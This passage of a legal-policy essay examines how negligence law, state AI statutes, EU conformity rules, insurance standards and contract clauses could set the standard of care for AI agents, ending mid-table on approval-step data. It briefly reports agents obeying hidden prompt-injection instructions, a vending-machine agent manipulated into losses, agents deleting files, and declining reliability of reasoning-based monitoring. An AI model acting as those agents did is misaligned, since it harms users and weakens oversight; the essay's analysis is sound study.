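In August 1915, a car hit and killed William Martin near Tarrytown, New York, as he drove a buggy after dark without the lights a statute required. The trial judge let the jury decide how much the missing lights mattered, and the jury found for Martin's widow. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court ruled for the driver of the car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that an unexcused failure to carry the lights was "negligence in itself".

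This rule, negligence per se, takes the question of breach away from the jury, but only for the kind of accident that the legislature meant to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), an English court rejected a claim over sheep that a storm had washed off a ship's deck. The shipowner had broken a rule requiring pens, but it was meant to stop disease spreading among animals. A defendant may also be excused, for example if obeying the statute would have been more dangerous than breaking it. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

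If a state required AI agents to get a person's permission before cancelling heating repairs, the owner of the flooded bookshop could prove breach by showing that the seller had left out the approval step, whatever other sellers did.

Obeying a statute helps a defendant much less. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless, because the legislature chose the limit for ordinary conditions. Under section 16 of the American Law Institute's torts restatement, compliance is only evidence of care. Legislatures can give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. Congress has set no such standards for AI agents.

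### State laws that reward a framework

Ohio's data security law gave companies a defence for following a listed framework, and some AI laws have tried something similar. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other things. A company that doesn't fix a violation within 60 days of a warning faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the violation is curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if it is not.

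The company avoids liability if it discovered the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework. The act names the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, and accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify. The incentive to follow a framework is limited, because a company that discovers a violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) has a defence without following one.

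The act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". This presumption may be less useful than it seems to a company facing a negligence claim, because the chapter's main rules for private companies depend on intent and none of them mentions reasonable care. Only the state can enforce those rules, and the act says it provides no basis for private lawsuits, which would probably also stop a claimant from treating a violation as negligence per se.

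If an agent deleted a Texan's files, the Texan would therefore sue under ordinary negligence law. The company could argue that the legislature wanted to encourage the use of NIST's profile. That would be a reason to let the jury see the profile, but it would not be a defence.

Colorado first adopted a stronger reward for compliance, then abandoned it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the act and the attorney general's rules. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the act also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while complying with a framework, such as NIST's together with ISO/IEC 42001.

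No company ever used either protection. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026. In May the state replaced the act before it took effect. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the requirements that were removed, including the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the mandatory risk management programmes. The state also removed the defence for following a framework.

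The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Nixon Peabody expects that date to hold because the legislature does not meet again until 11 January (*Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

The new act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, so it would not apply to the agent that cancelled the boiler repair. If an employer's system helps reject a job applicant, the employer must explain the system's role within 30 days. It must also let the applicant correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and complying with them is not a defence under any other law.

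The act's definition of "meaningful human review" could still be useful in lawsuits over agents. It requires a reviewer who has authority to override the decision, has training, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". An expert witness could use this list to explain why an employee who clicks "approve" 200 times a day is a weak safeguard. The definition would serve only as evidence, because the legislature wrote it for other decisions.

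Federal policy may weaken such state laws. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that change their models' outputs to satisfy state law. According to the law blog Inside Privacy (2026), the agency reasons that users expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers, so a company that steers answers toward an undisclosed goal may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with state law. The proposal uses Colorado's act as an example and suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such conduct. Comments closed on 31 July.

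A policy statement does not bind courts, and this theory concerns what a model tells people. A state law requiring agents to ask before deleting files would not make their answers less accurate, so the FTC would need a different argument against it.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

European law gives written standards a more definite effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the act's requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards that cover them. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but those that don't must show compliance in another way. An authority can rebut the presumption by proving that a system falls short.

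Most of these standards do not exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026. Partly because the standards were late, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

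The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires of companies providing high-risk AI. The standards bodies' own *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes it as part of a broader suite that is not specific to any sector. For now, a company can earn the presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity, which other articles cover.

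An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The EU's AI Office indicated in 2024 that the standard did not fully match the act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith's newsletter post about a European standard that was then still a draft.

The harmonised standards may also not cover many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU drafted the act before agents came into wide use. Most agents count as AI systems, but most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk ones, meaning safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses. Screening job applicants is a listed use. An agent that books groceries or tidies a company's files is normally not high-risk, so it has no high-risk requirements that following a standard could be presumed to satisfy.

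The act's measures of performance may be a poor fit even for high-risk agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. It found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed it. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Each sale might have looked acceptable on its own, so a test that scores single outputs could miss the failure. A good standard would have to require tests of how an agent behaves over weeks, including when people try to exploit it.

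Developers of the models that agents run on also have no harmonised standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one and had instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code can help them show compliance, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

Because the presumption is valuable, companies have an interest in who writes the standards. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in writing them could weaken the limits on agents. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The case record, published with a reply from the Commission (2026), shows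 that the inquiry found no maladministration.

Article 40 binds the authorities that enforce the AI Act. A national court hearing a negligence claim could treat conformity as evidence of care, but the article does not require it to. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its rules on strict liability for defective products. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to put it into national law. It expressly counts software as a product, including agents sold as software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

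Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must take relevant safety requirements into account. If the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This rule closely resembles negligence per se, including the limit on the kind of damage covered, which defeated the sheep owner's claim. The presumption also arises if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

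Harmonised standards are voluntary, so departing from one does not trigger the presumption, but breaking the legal requirement it supports can. A manufacturer that followed the standard has useful evidence but can still lose. It has a complete defence only if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement.

Manufacturers can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the older directive and held that it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on the practices and safety standards of the manufacturer's industry.

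A company whose agent obeyed hidden instructions on a web page, an attack called prompt injection, could therefore not defend itself by showing that every competitor's agent did the same, because researchers have published work on such attacks for years. Member states may also exclude the defence in some circumstances. Where it exists, a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect became discoverable while the product was still under its control, for example through software updates. This matters for agents because their makers keep updating them after sale.

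The directive's main limit is that it does not cover damage to property people use only for work. It compensates them for death, injury, other property damage and the loss of personal data. The bookshop's owner could not claim for ruined stock, but a tenant living above the shop could claim for ruined furniture without having to prove what a careful seller of maintenance agents would have done.

### Insurance and the boiler code

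Insurers can make a precaution compulsory in practice long before the law requires it. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. The next year, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold insurance together with regular inspections. Owners had to fix the problems inspectors found to keep their coverage.

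This helped only where owners bought insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded with detailed rules on boilers, and other states began writing different ones, which made it harder for manufacturers to sell across state lines. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and produced the first edition of its boiler code, dated 1914, using rules and experience that insurers had built up over decades. States then adopted the code into law, almost fifty years after Hartford's first inspections, and breaking it could become negligence per se.

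The process can go faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. In 1995 the laboratory investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparks in wiring. It issued a standard in 1996, and the national electrical code required the device in 1999. The paper links this requirement to a fall in home electrical fires from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements to houses may explain part of the fall.

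Insurers have so far put more effort into avoiding AI risk than into inspecting it. Most of their exposure to agents sits in general liability, professional and cyber policies that do not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, released optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, also filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it treats a chatbot that drafts letters the same as an agent that sends money.

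An exclusion can leave a victim unpaid, though it does not change what reasonable care requires. If the bookshop sued a small software company with no cover for AI, it might win a judgment that the company could not pay. The exclusion also gives the company a reason to buy separate AI insurance, and the new insurer can ask about permissions, logs and approval steps before agreeing to cover it. Trout and colleagues report that such policies currently pay up to $50 million, far less than the largest companies will need.

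The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company released AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025 in an attempt to repeat the insurers' earlier success. To be certified, a company must adopt specific safeguards, and its agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards. The four differ most clearly in how they deal with hallucinations, the false statements AI models sometimes make.

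| Standard | Issuer | Revision | Minimum test scores? | Treatment of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards body | Every few years | No | Not mentioned; general rule that a company must define its own checks |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US government | Every few years | No | Generative AI Profile recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, a private body | Unknown | No | General control on checking outputs |
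| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Requires particular safeguards, such as showing users the sources of an answer |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC. Readers can check the comparison against the published texts it relies on, but the view that a standard for agents should be detailed and change often also favours the company's product. Quarterly revision would make it even harder to establish which version applied on the day of an accident.

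Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to NIST's framework more than to ISO/IEC 42001. They point to cybersecurity, where they say US courts rarely use ISO 27001, the international security standard, and usually turn to NIST's cybersecurity framework. They suggest that judges and claimants prefer free documents, especially ones from a US government body.

This is plausible, and price matters to a claimant with little money for experts. But American courts have seldom ruled in detail on reasonable data security, so the pattern rests on few cases. The judge in *Bhoodai* also readily accepted ISO standards as evidence. The choice may matter less than it seems, because neither document settles when an agent must stop and ask. Trout and colleagues, like Hurwitz and Lu, doubt that a certificate alone will decide a negligence case, though they think the records from a good audit would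 help the defence.

A certificate has more direct force in an insurance contract. An insurer could require certification and dispute a claim if the certificate had lapsed, as already happens with ISO 27001 in cyber insurance. This gives companies a strong reason to maintain their safeguards. But if a company fails to maintain them, the dispute may leave the victim suing a company that cannot pay.

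### "Good industry practice" clauses

Payment-card contracts turned PCI DSS from a voluntary standard into a requirement for millions of shops. Contracts for AI agents rarely impose one detailed standard, but many require the supplier to follow "good industry practice". *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, by the UK law firm Bristows, explains that this generally means the skill and care expected of a reasonably capable and responsible organisation in the same industry. Without such a clause, English law usually implies a promise of reasonable care and skill, and courts also judge that care and skill against the industry's standard.

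Suppose a retailer buys a customer-service agent under such a clause, and the agent refunds $300,000 to people who never bought anything. If the retailer sued, an expert would describe how capable suppliers were testing and restricting such agents at the time, and the court would compare the supplier's work with those practices. Because the clause does not fix a particular set of practices, the supplier's duty rises as the industry improves, without a contract amendment.

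In one respect, a contract that requires the supplier to follow industry practice protects the supplier more than negligence law does. A jury in a negligence case can decide that the whole industry was careless, but a retailer that agreed to industry practice will find it harder to complain when it got exactly that. The retailer could still argue that a very lax practice does not count, because the usual definition of industry practice includes the word "responsible".

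Bristows acknowledges that there are no widely accepted norms for agents yet, but suggests what good practice might include. Suppliers would test for hallucinations before release, start with tightly restricted agents doing clearly defined tasks, log incidents and tell users about known limitations. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) gives companies hiring a contractor to build agents a more technical list, which includes giving each agent only the access it needs, human approval for sensitive actions, logs of tool use, and tests against prompt injection. The firm also warns that human review can be counterproductive in security software that has to react quickly.

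These lists are advice from two law firms and do not show what most suppliers do. They could still help create a custom. If enough customers' lawyers copy them into contracts, suppliers will routinely build the controls, and an expert in a later negligence case could truthfully call those controls normal practice. But many of the contracts will be confidential, so a claimant might have to prove the custom from suppliers' manuals and testimony.

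For now, suppliers' contracts tend to remove much of the protection the clause gives. According to Bristows, they commonly exclude liability for an agent's mistaken actions and make the customer responsible for reviewing those actions. A customer that proves bad practice must also prove that the practice caused the mistake, which is difficult when an agent may not behave the same way twice.

Bristows questions how courts will apply these terms to agents that work without regular human checks, since English judges are reluctant to interpret a contract so that a party's main promise means almost nothing. Many contracts also cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Mayer Brown notes that market standards on liability for agents have yet to develop. Colorado's new act will void clauses that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination.

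An outsider such as the bookshop owner usually cannot enforce a contract between the seller and the property company, but the contract may still be good evidence. If it required the property company to check every repair the agent cancelled, the owner could use that clause to show that both businesses had foreseen wrong cancellations and had agreed who should catch them.

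## Why an early standard can persist after it is outdated

A contract that requires "good industry practice" should become stricter as the industry improves. But some industries keep a practice for decades after experts have given up on it. Lock-in occurs when a practice or standard persists because changing it is costly or legally risky, even when a better one exists. Negligence law can contribute to this. Courts may treat the extra precautions of cautious companies as the new minimum, and they may make trying a different precaution riskier than keeping the usual one.

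### How extra caution becomes the minimum

Tests that doctors order only for fear of lawsuits can become customary, and *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson 2008) argues that the process can then repeat. In its example, a doctor is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected but orders an ultrasound in case a jury later blames her for missing a cancer. Once most doctors do the same, a doctor who wants a margin of safety has to order a biopsy as well.

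This feedback occurs only if courts take the legal standard partly from what people do, and people consistently do more or less than the standard requires. Gibson compares it to a speed limit that keeps resetting to the average speed of the past day's traffic. If most drivers stay a little below the limit to avoid a ticket, the limit keeps falling, and if most go a little over, it keeps rising.

Gibson relies on a 1984 study by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who showed that people do more than a vague rule requires when extra care costs little and even careful people may be held liable. People do less than the rule requires when cutting corners saves a lot and they will probably avoid liability.

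An invented example shows how far the standard could move. Purchasing agents must stop for a person's approval on any order above a certain size, and courts regard $1,000 as the reasonable threshold. To be safe, every seller sets its own threshold 20% lower. If courts simply adopt what sellers do, the legal threshold drops to $800, sellers move to $640, and the process continues. If courts instead give custom half the weight and give the other half to their own view that $1,000 is right, each new threshold is:

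0.5 × (0.8 × old threshold) + 0.5 × $1,000

| Round | Legal threshold if custom decides | Legal threshold if custom counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $800 | $900 |
| 2 | $640 | $860 |
| 3 | $512 | $844 |
| 5 | $328 | $835 |
| Long run | Approaches $0 | $833 |

If approval requests increase as the threshold falls, a user who began with ten a day has about thirty after five rounds in the middle column, and can give each one a third as much attention. The agents would look more cautious, but the approval step would protect people less. In the right-hand column, the change almost stops after three rounds. This fits Gibson's view that the feedback is weaker where courts consult custom without deferring to it, as they do in most negligence cases.

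He therefore looked for evidence in medicine, where courts have deferred most. His main example is electronic fetal monitoring, which continuously records a baby's heart rate during labour to detect a lack of oxygen. Hospitals adopted it around 1970 without testing it against the older method of listening with a stethoscope at intervals. A researcher ran the first randomised trial in 1976, hoping to convince reluctant mothers, and found that monitoring did not improve outcomes. Later trials found that it reduced seizures in newborns, but it led to more caesareans and was no better than the stethoscope at preventing death or lasting impairment. Even so, doctors used it in about 43% of American births in 1980 and 85% in 2002.

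Fear of lawsuits cannot explain all of this. Manufacturers promoted the monitors, *Life* magazine praised them, and doctors believed they would prevent brain damage. Gibson's argument is more convincing about the later years, when the trial results were available. An obstetrician who went back to the stethoscope would have had to defend that choice to a jury if a baby was born with brain damage.

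Medicine also lacks a restraint on excess precaution that most industries have, because insurance usually pays for extra tests and doctors often earn a fee for them. A business that uses an agent loses staff time to each unnecessary approval request, and it can switch to a seller whose agent asks less often. For agents, the feedback could therefore lower the standard. If sellers compete by removing approval steps and victims rarely sue, the practice that courts later see as normal may be laxer than they would have required at the start.

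### The penalty for trying a better method

Parchomovsky and Stein's *Torts and Innovation* (2008) argues that courts' reliance on custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy conventional methods. In its example, a doctor invents a way of stabilising accident victims' heads that injures 2% of patients, while the customary method costs the same and injures 5%. Doctors who use the new method may still lose every lawsuit, while those who follow custom may win every one.

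The table applies those rates to 1,000 patients and uses an invented figure of $100,000 for each injury.

| | Customary method | Jane's method |
|---|---|---|
| Patients injured | 50 | 20 |
| Harm to patients | $5 million | $2 million |
| Lawsuits the hospital loses | 0 | 20 |
| Damages the hospital pays | $0 | $2 million |

A hospital that switched would prevent thirty injuries but pay $2 million in damages. The result is less extreme if following custom is not a complete defence. Suppose hospitals using the customary method lose one case in ten, so they pay for five injuries. Jane's method would then reduce their damages only if they lost fewer than five of its twenty cases, or less than 25%.

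Ordinary negligence law should treat Jane better than this, because departing from custom counts against a defendant only if it increases the risk. But she would need good evidence that her method was safer, and early users of a new method have few results to cite. Some state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus. Parchomovsky and Stein expect inventors to respond by making small improvements to conventional methods. They propose either replacing custom's special status with a comparison of costs and benefits, or giving worthwhile innovations the same status as custom.

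Evidence on whether liability discourages invention is limited. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices, on average, after states limited the liability of health care providers. A Cato Institute summary suggests one reason may be that the threat of lawsuits leads doctors to adopt technologies that are safer or help them manage risk. This is evidence against the idea that liability simply suppresses new technology. It does not settle the argument about custom, because a cap on damages changes how much a losing doctor pays without changing the test for carelessness.

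### When states changed whose custom counted

American states once judged doctors by what other doctors in the area did. Many later adopted a national standard, in different years. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these changes to test whether the legal standard affects treatment. He analysed hospital discharge records from 1977 to 2005 to measure how far each state's use of various treatments and diagnostic procedures, mainly for childbirth and heart disease, was from the national rate. He compared how this gap changed in states that adopted the national standard and in states that did not.

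The gap between a state's rate and the national rate narrowed by 30% to 50% after the state switched to a national standard of care. For example, if doctors performed caesareans in 20% of births nationally and 30% in one state, the state's rate would fall to between 25% and 27%. Rates fell in states where they had been unusually high and rose where they had been unusually low, as Frakes explains in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (2015). He found no accompanying change in patients' health. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), which he wrote with two colleagues, reports a similar pattern in surgery rates that was stronger in rural counties.

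The older rule had therefore helped preserve local habits. A doctor in a high-use state who followed the national pattern risked liability for departing from local custom, and the change in law removed that risk. But at least half of the gap remained, so training, fees and local opinion probably mattered too. Frakes also suggests that a change in practice can outlast the legal pressure that caused it, because young doctors learn from the doctors around them.

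*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) used more direct measures of care, such as cancer screening and avoidable hospital admissions. Quality improved where the national standard was higher than the local one, and did not fall where it was lower. Capping damages made little difference to quality. This suggests that telling people what the law expects can change their behaviour more than changing the size of the penalty does. The effect would probably be weaker for AI companies, since courts generally treat custom as only one piece of evidence when judging their conduct.

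### Chemical limits from the 1960s

Official standards can be even harder to change than customs. When Congress created OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, it let the agency adopt some existing standards without a hearing or public comment. On 29 May 1971 OSHA adopted limits on workers' exposure to chemicals in the air. The limits came from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists (FACOSH, 2019). Most are still in force, although OSHA has written separate rules for some substances, such as asbestos and lead.

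In 1989 OSHA tried to update the limits for 428 substances at once. It set stricter or first-time limits for 376 of them, left 51 unchanged and raised one, according to OSHA (1993). Industry groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO challenged the new rule, according to the court's opinion on Justia. In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole update because OSHA lacked substantial evidence to support it, according to ELR's summary of the ruling, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992).

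OSHA returned to the 1971 limits, which it had never had to support with such evidence. For hexane, a solvent that can damage nerves, OSHA still allows an average of 500 parts per million over a working day, while the hygienists' association now recommends a limit of 50.

The association updates its list regularly, and any employer can follow it voluntarily. But ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports a survey of the trade magazine's subscribers, who may not represent all employers, in which 85% said they used OSHA's limits and only 35% used the newer list. Lawsuits have also put little pressure on employers to go further, because injured American workers usually claim through a no-fault compensation scheme and cannot sue their employer for negligence. Juries therefore have few chances to decide that a whole trade is careless.

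### Passwords that expired every ninety days

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote advice on passwords that the agency published the following year. Organisations concluded from it that passwords should mix capitals, numbers and symbols and be changed regularly. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of the advice. He had wanted to study real passwords but could not get the data, and had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s.

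By 2010 there was good evidence against forced password changes. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied the old passwords of more than 7,700 university accounts. People tended to make small, predictable changes, such as raising a number by one. The researchers' software could work out the next password from an earlier one within a few seconds for about 41% of the accounts they tested.

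That same year the FTC accused Twitter of poor security, partly for not making administrators change their passwords periodically, for example every 90 days. Privacy lawyers follow the FTC's complaints and would have concluded that dropping the rule was risky. In 2017 NIST reversed the advice, telling organisations to stop requiring special characters and routine changes, and to reject passwords that were common or already stolen. In 2025 it made these recommendations requirements for systems that follow its guidelines.

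Until 2024, the version of PCI DSS in force still required staff with access to card systems to change their passwords every 90 days. Nevada has written PCI DSS into law, so a shop there that followed NIST's advice against routine changes could have broken state law. The current version offers an alternative to routine changes.

The rule could last even if nobody believed in it. A security manager who kept it had an easy answer for an auditor, while one who dropped it had to explain why, and would have had more to explain if hackers later got in. Copying the rule into other documents made it harder to remove, because each document had its own committee and revision schedule.

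### Noise and the knitting factories

An English case concerned how long employers could safely rely on an official code. In 1972 the British government published a code of practice that limited noise at work to 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. The code described this as a maximum, not a desirable level. Scientists already knew that some people would lose hearing at lower levels, and by the mid-1970s they could estimate the risk fairly well.

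Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory where the noise was usually between 85 and 90 decibels, and she sued over the damage to her hearing. The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when it became clear that stricter rules were coming. He allowed such employers time to respond and made them liable from January 1990. He made two larger companies liable from January 1985 because they had understood the danger better. The Court of Appeal thought that every employer should have acted by 1978.

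In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates by three votes to two. Lord Dyson, in the majority, wrote that following a code will often be a defence but is not automatically one. He said the defence could fail if lobbying had weakened the code, if everyone in the field had become resigned to the danger, or if the code had fallen behind technology and scientific understanding.

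Despite those exceptions, an ordinary employer could rely on the 1972 limit for about seventeen years. The majority did not expect every factory owner to follow the research on hearing loss. The result for the two larger companies is more useful to people harmed by AI agents, because developers study their own systems closely and often know about a weakness before their customers do. That result may also discourage some companies from looking for weaknesses, although a court can hold a company responsible for what it should have known.

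### Why X-rays spread quickly

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and announced them at the end of the year. By February 1896, doctors in Europe and America were using them on patients, although no custom supported the practice. That December, about a year after the discovery, a judge in Denver allowed X-ray images as evidence in a malpractice case against a surgeon accused of missing a broken thigh bone.

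Parchomovsky and Stein accept that legal risk does not stop every innovation, and they expect large improvements to reach the market despite the extra liability. X-rays of broken bones were obviously useful, and doctors could add them to their usual examination without giving anything up. A modest improvement that replaces a customary precaution is harder to introduce, particularly when its only benefit is fewer accidents.

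Precautions against the rays spread much more slowly. Patients and operators suffered burns as early as 1896, and Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Thomas Edison, died of cancer in 1904. The first international recommendations on protection came in 1928. Doctors had an immediate reason to buy an X-ray machine, but no such reason to pay for shielding against injuries that might appear years later. Companies may likewise adopt more capable agents faster than they adopt new ways of controlling them.

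### Agents and the length of a lawsuit

Any standard for agents will face much faster change than the chemical limits or the noise code did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks.

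A lawsuit could plausibly take three years from accident to verdict, which is long enough for ten doublings:

36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If the trend continued, an agent that could do one-hour tasks at the time of the accident would have successors by the verdict that could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The trend may not last, but even half as many doublings would mean tasks 32 times as long. METR's measure does not show how often agents cause harm.

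The jury would judge the company by what was reasonable on the day of the accident, so the delay need not make the verdict wrong. The problem arises when other companies' lawyers use the verdict to advise on newer agents. Suppose the jury found a company careless because its coding agent did not ask for approval before each command that changed a file. At twenty such commands an hour, a one-hour task would produce twenty requests, which a person could read, but a 1,000-hour task would produce 20,000. A company that replaced these requests with tighter limits on what the agent could reach might be safer, but it would be giving up the one precaution that a jury was known to have wanted.

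The same problem could affect precautions that depend on how models work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check.

Courts may also receive an outdated account of what the industry does. Gibson cites a later study of the glaucoma case *Helling v. Carey* that found many eye doctors were already testing younger patients, even though the experts at trial agreed that they were not. If experts can be wrong about an established profession, they could easily be wrong about which safeguards agent companies used three years earlier, especially when the companies change them every few months.

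AI standards are being written before anyone has much experience of accidents, so they are more likely to contain mistakes like those in Burr's password advice. Lord Dyson's exception for codes that have fallen behind could help claimants, and courts may have to apply it to guidance only two or three years old. They would then have to decide when an ordinary company should have noticed that the guidance no longer worked, and whether the developer knew sooner.

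## What companies that build and run AI agents do now

A practice can become a custom only after enough companies have adopted it. For AI agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of how many have. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and the coding agent Claude Code. Five operate a browser or a device, and thirteen are platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own work. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and demonstrations, then asked the companies for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

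The researchers did not test the agents. A blank in their data means they found no public information, so their counts probably understate what companies do. The counts better reflect what a claimant could prove without access to the private files of the defendant's competitors. The sample leaves out agents built for a single field, such as tools that can only write code.

### Human approval steps

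An approval step should catch a wrong or malicious action before it takes effect, which matters most when nobody can undo it. Companies differ on what triggers the step. Three of the 30 agents, all tools for programmers, ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 have a mode in which the user watches critical actions live.

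These counts are rough. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, don't let the user step in once a task has started, so at least one agent seems to appear in both groups, unless the four include products from another category. The counts also seem to leave out some approval steps. On HubSpot's platform, for example, actions need approval unless the business building the agent changes the setting, although agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Six of the business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, let agents run with nobody involved once an event such as a new email triggers them.

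One approval can also cover many later actions. Tencent's coding agent needs no approval to read files. Approval to edit them lasts for one session, and approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command, according to a case study in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The software can still ask again if a command looks suspicious.

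*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents used by Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

"In some way" covers much more than an approval step, and Claude classified the calls one at a time. The data come from one company's customers, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so the data are weak evidence about agents that do other work, such as scheduling boiler repairs.

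### Approval by habit

An approval step protects people only if someone reads the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they are careless, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do consider some decisions carefully.

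Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers were working in a test environment on code that was not their own, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Even so, the gap is large enough to affect the comparison of burden and risk. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes customer records, the expected loss was $50,000 a year and the approval step cost $20,000. If the catch rates from the experiment applied there, the savings would be:

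| Precaution | Bad deletions caught | Loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
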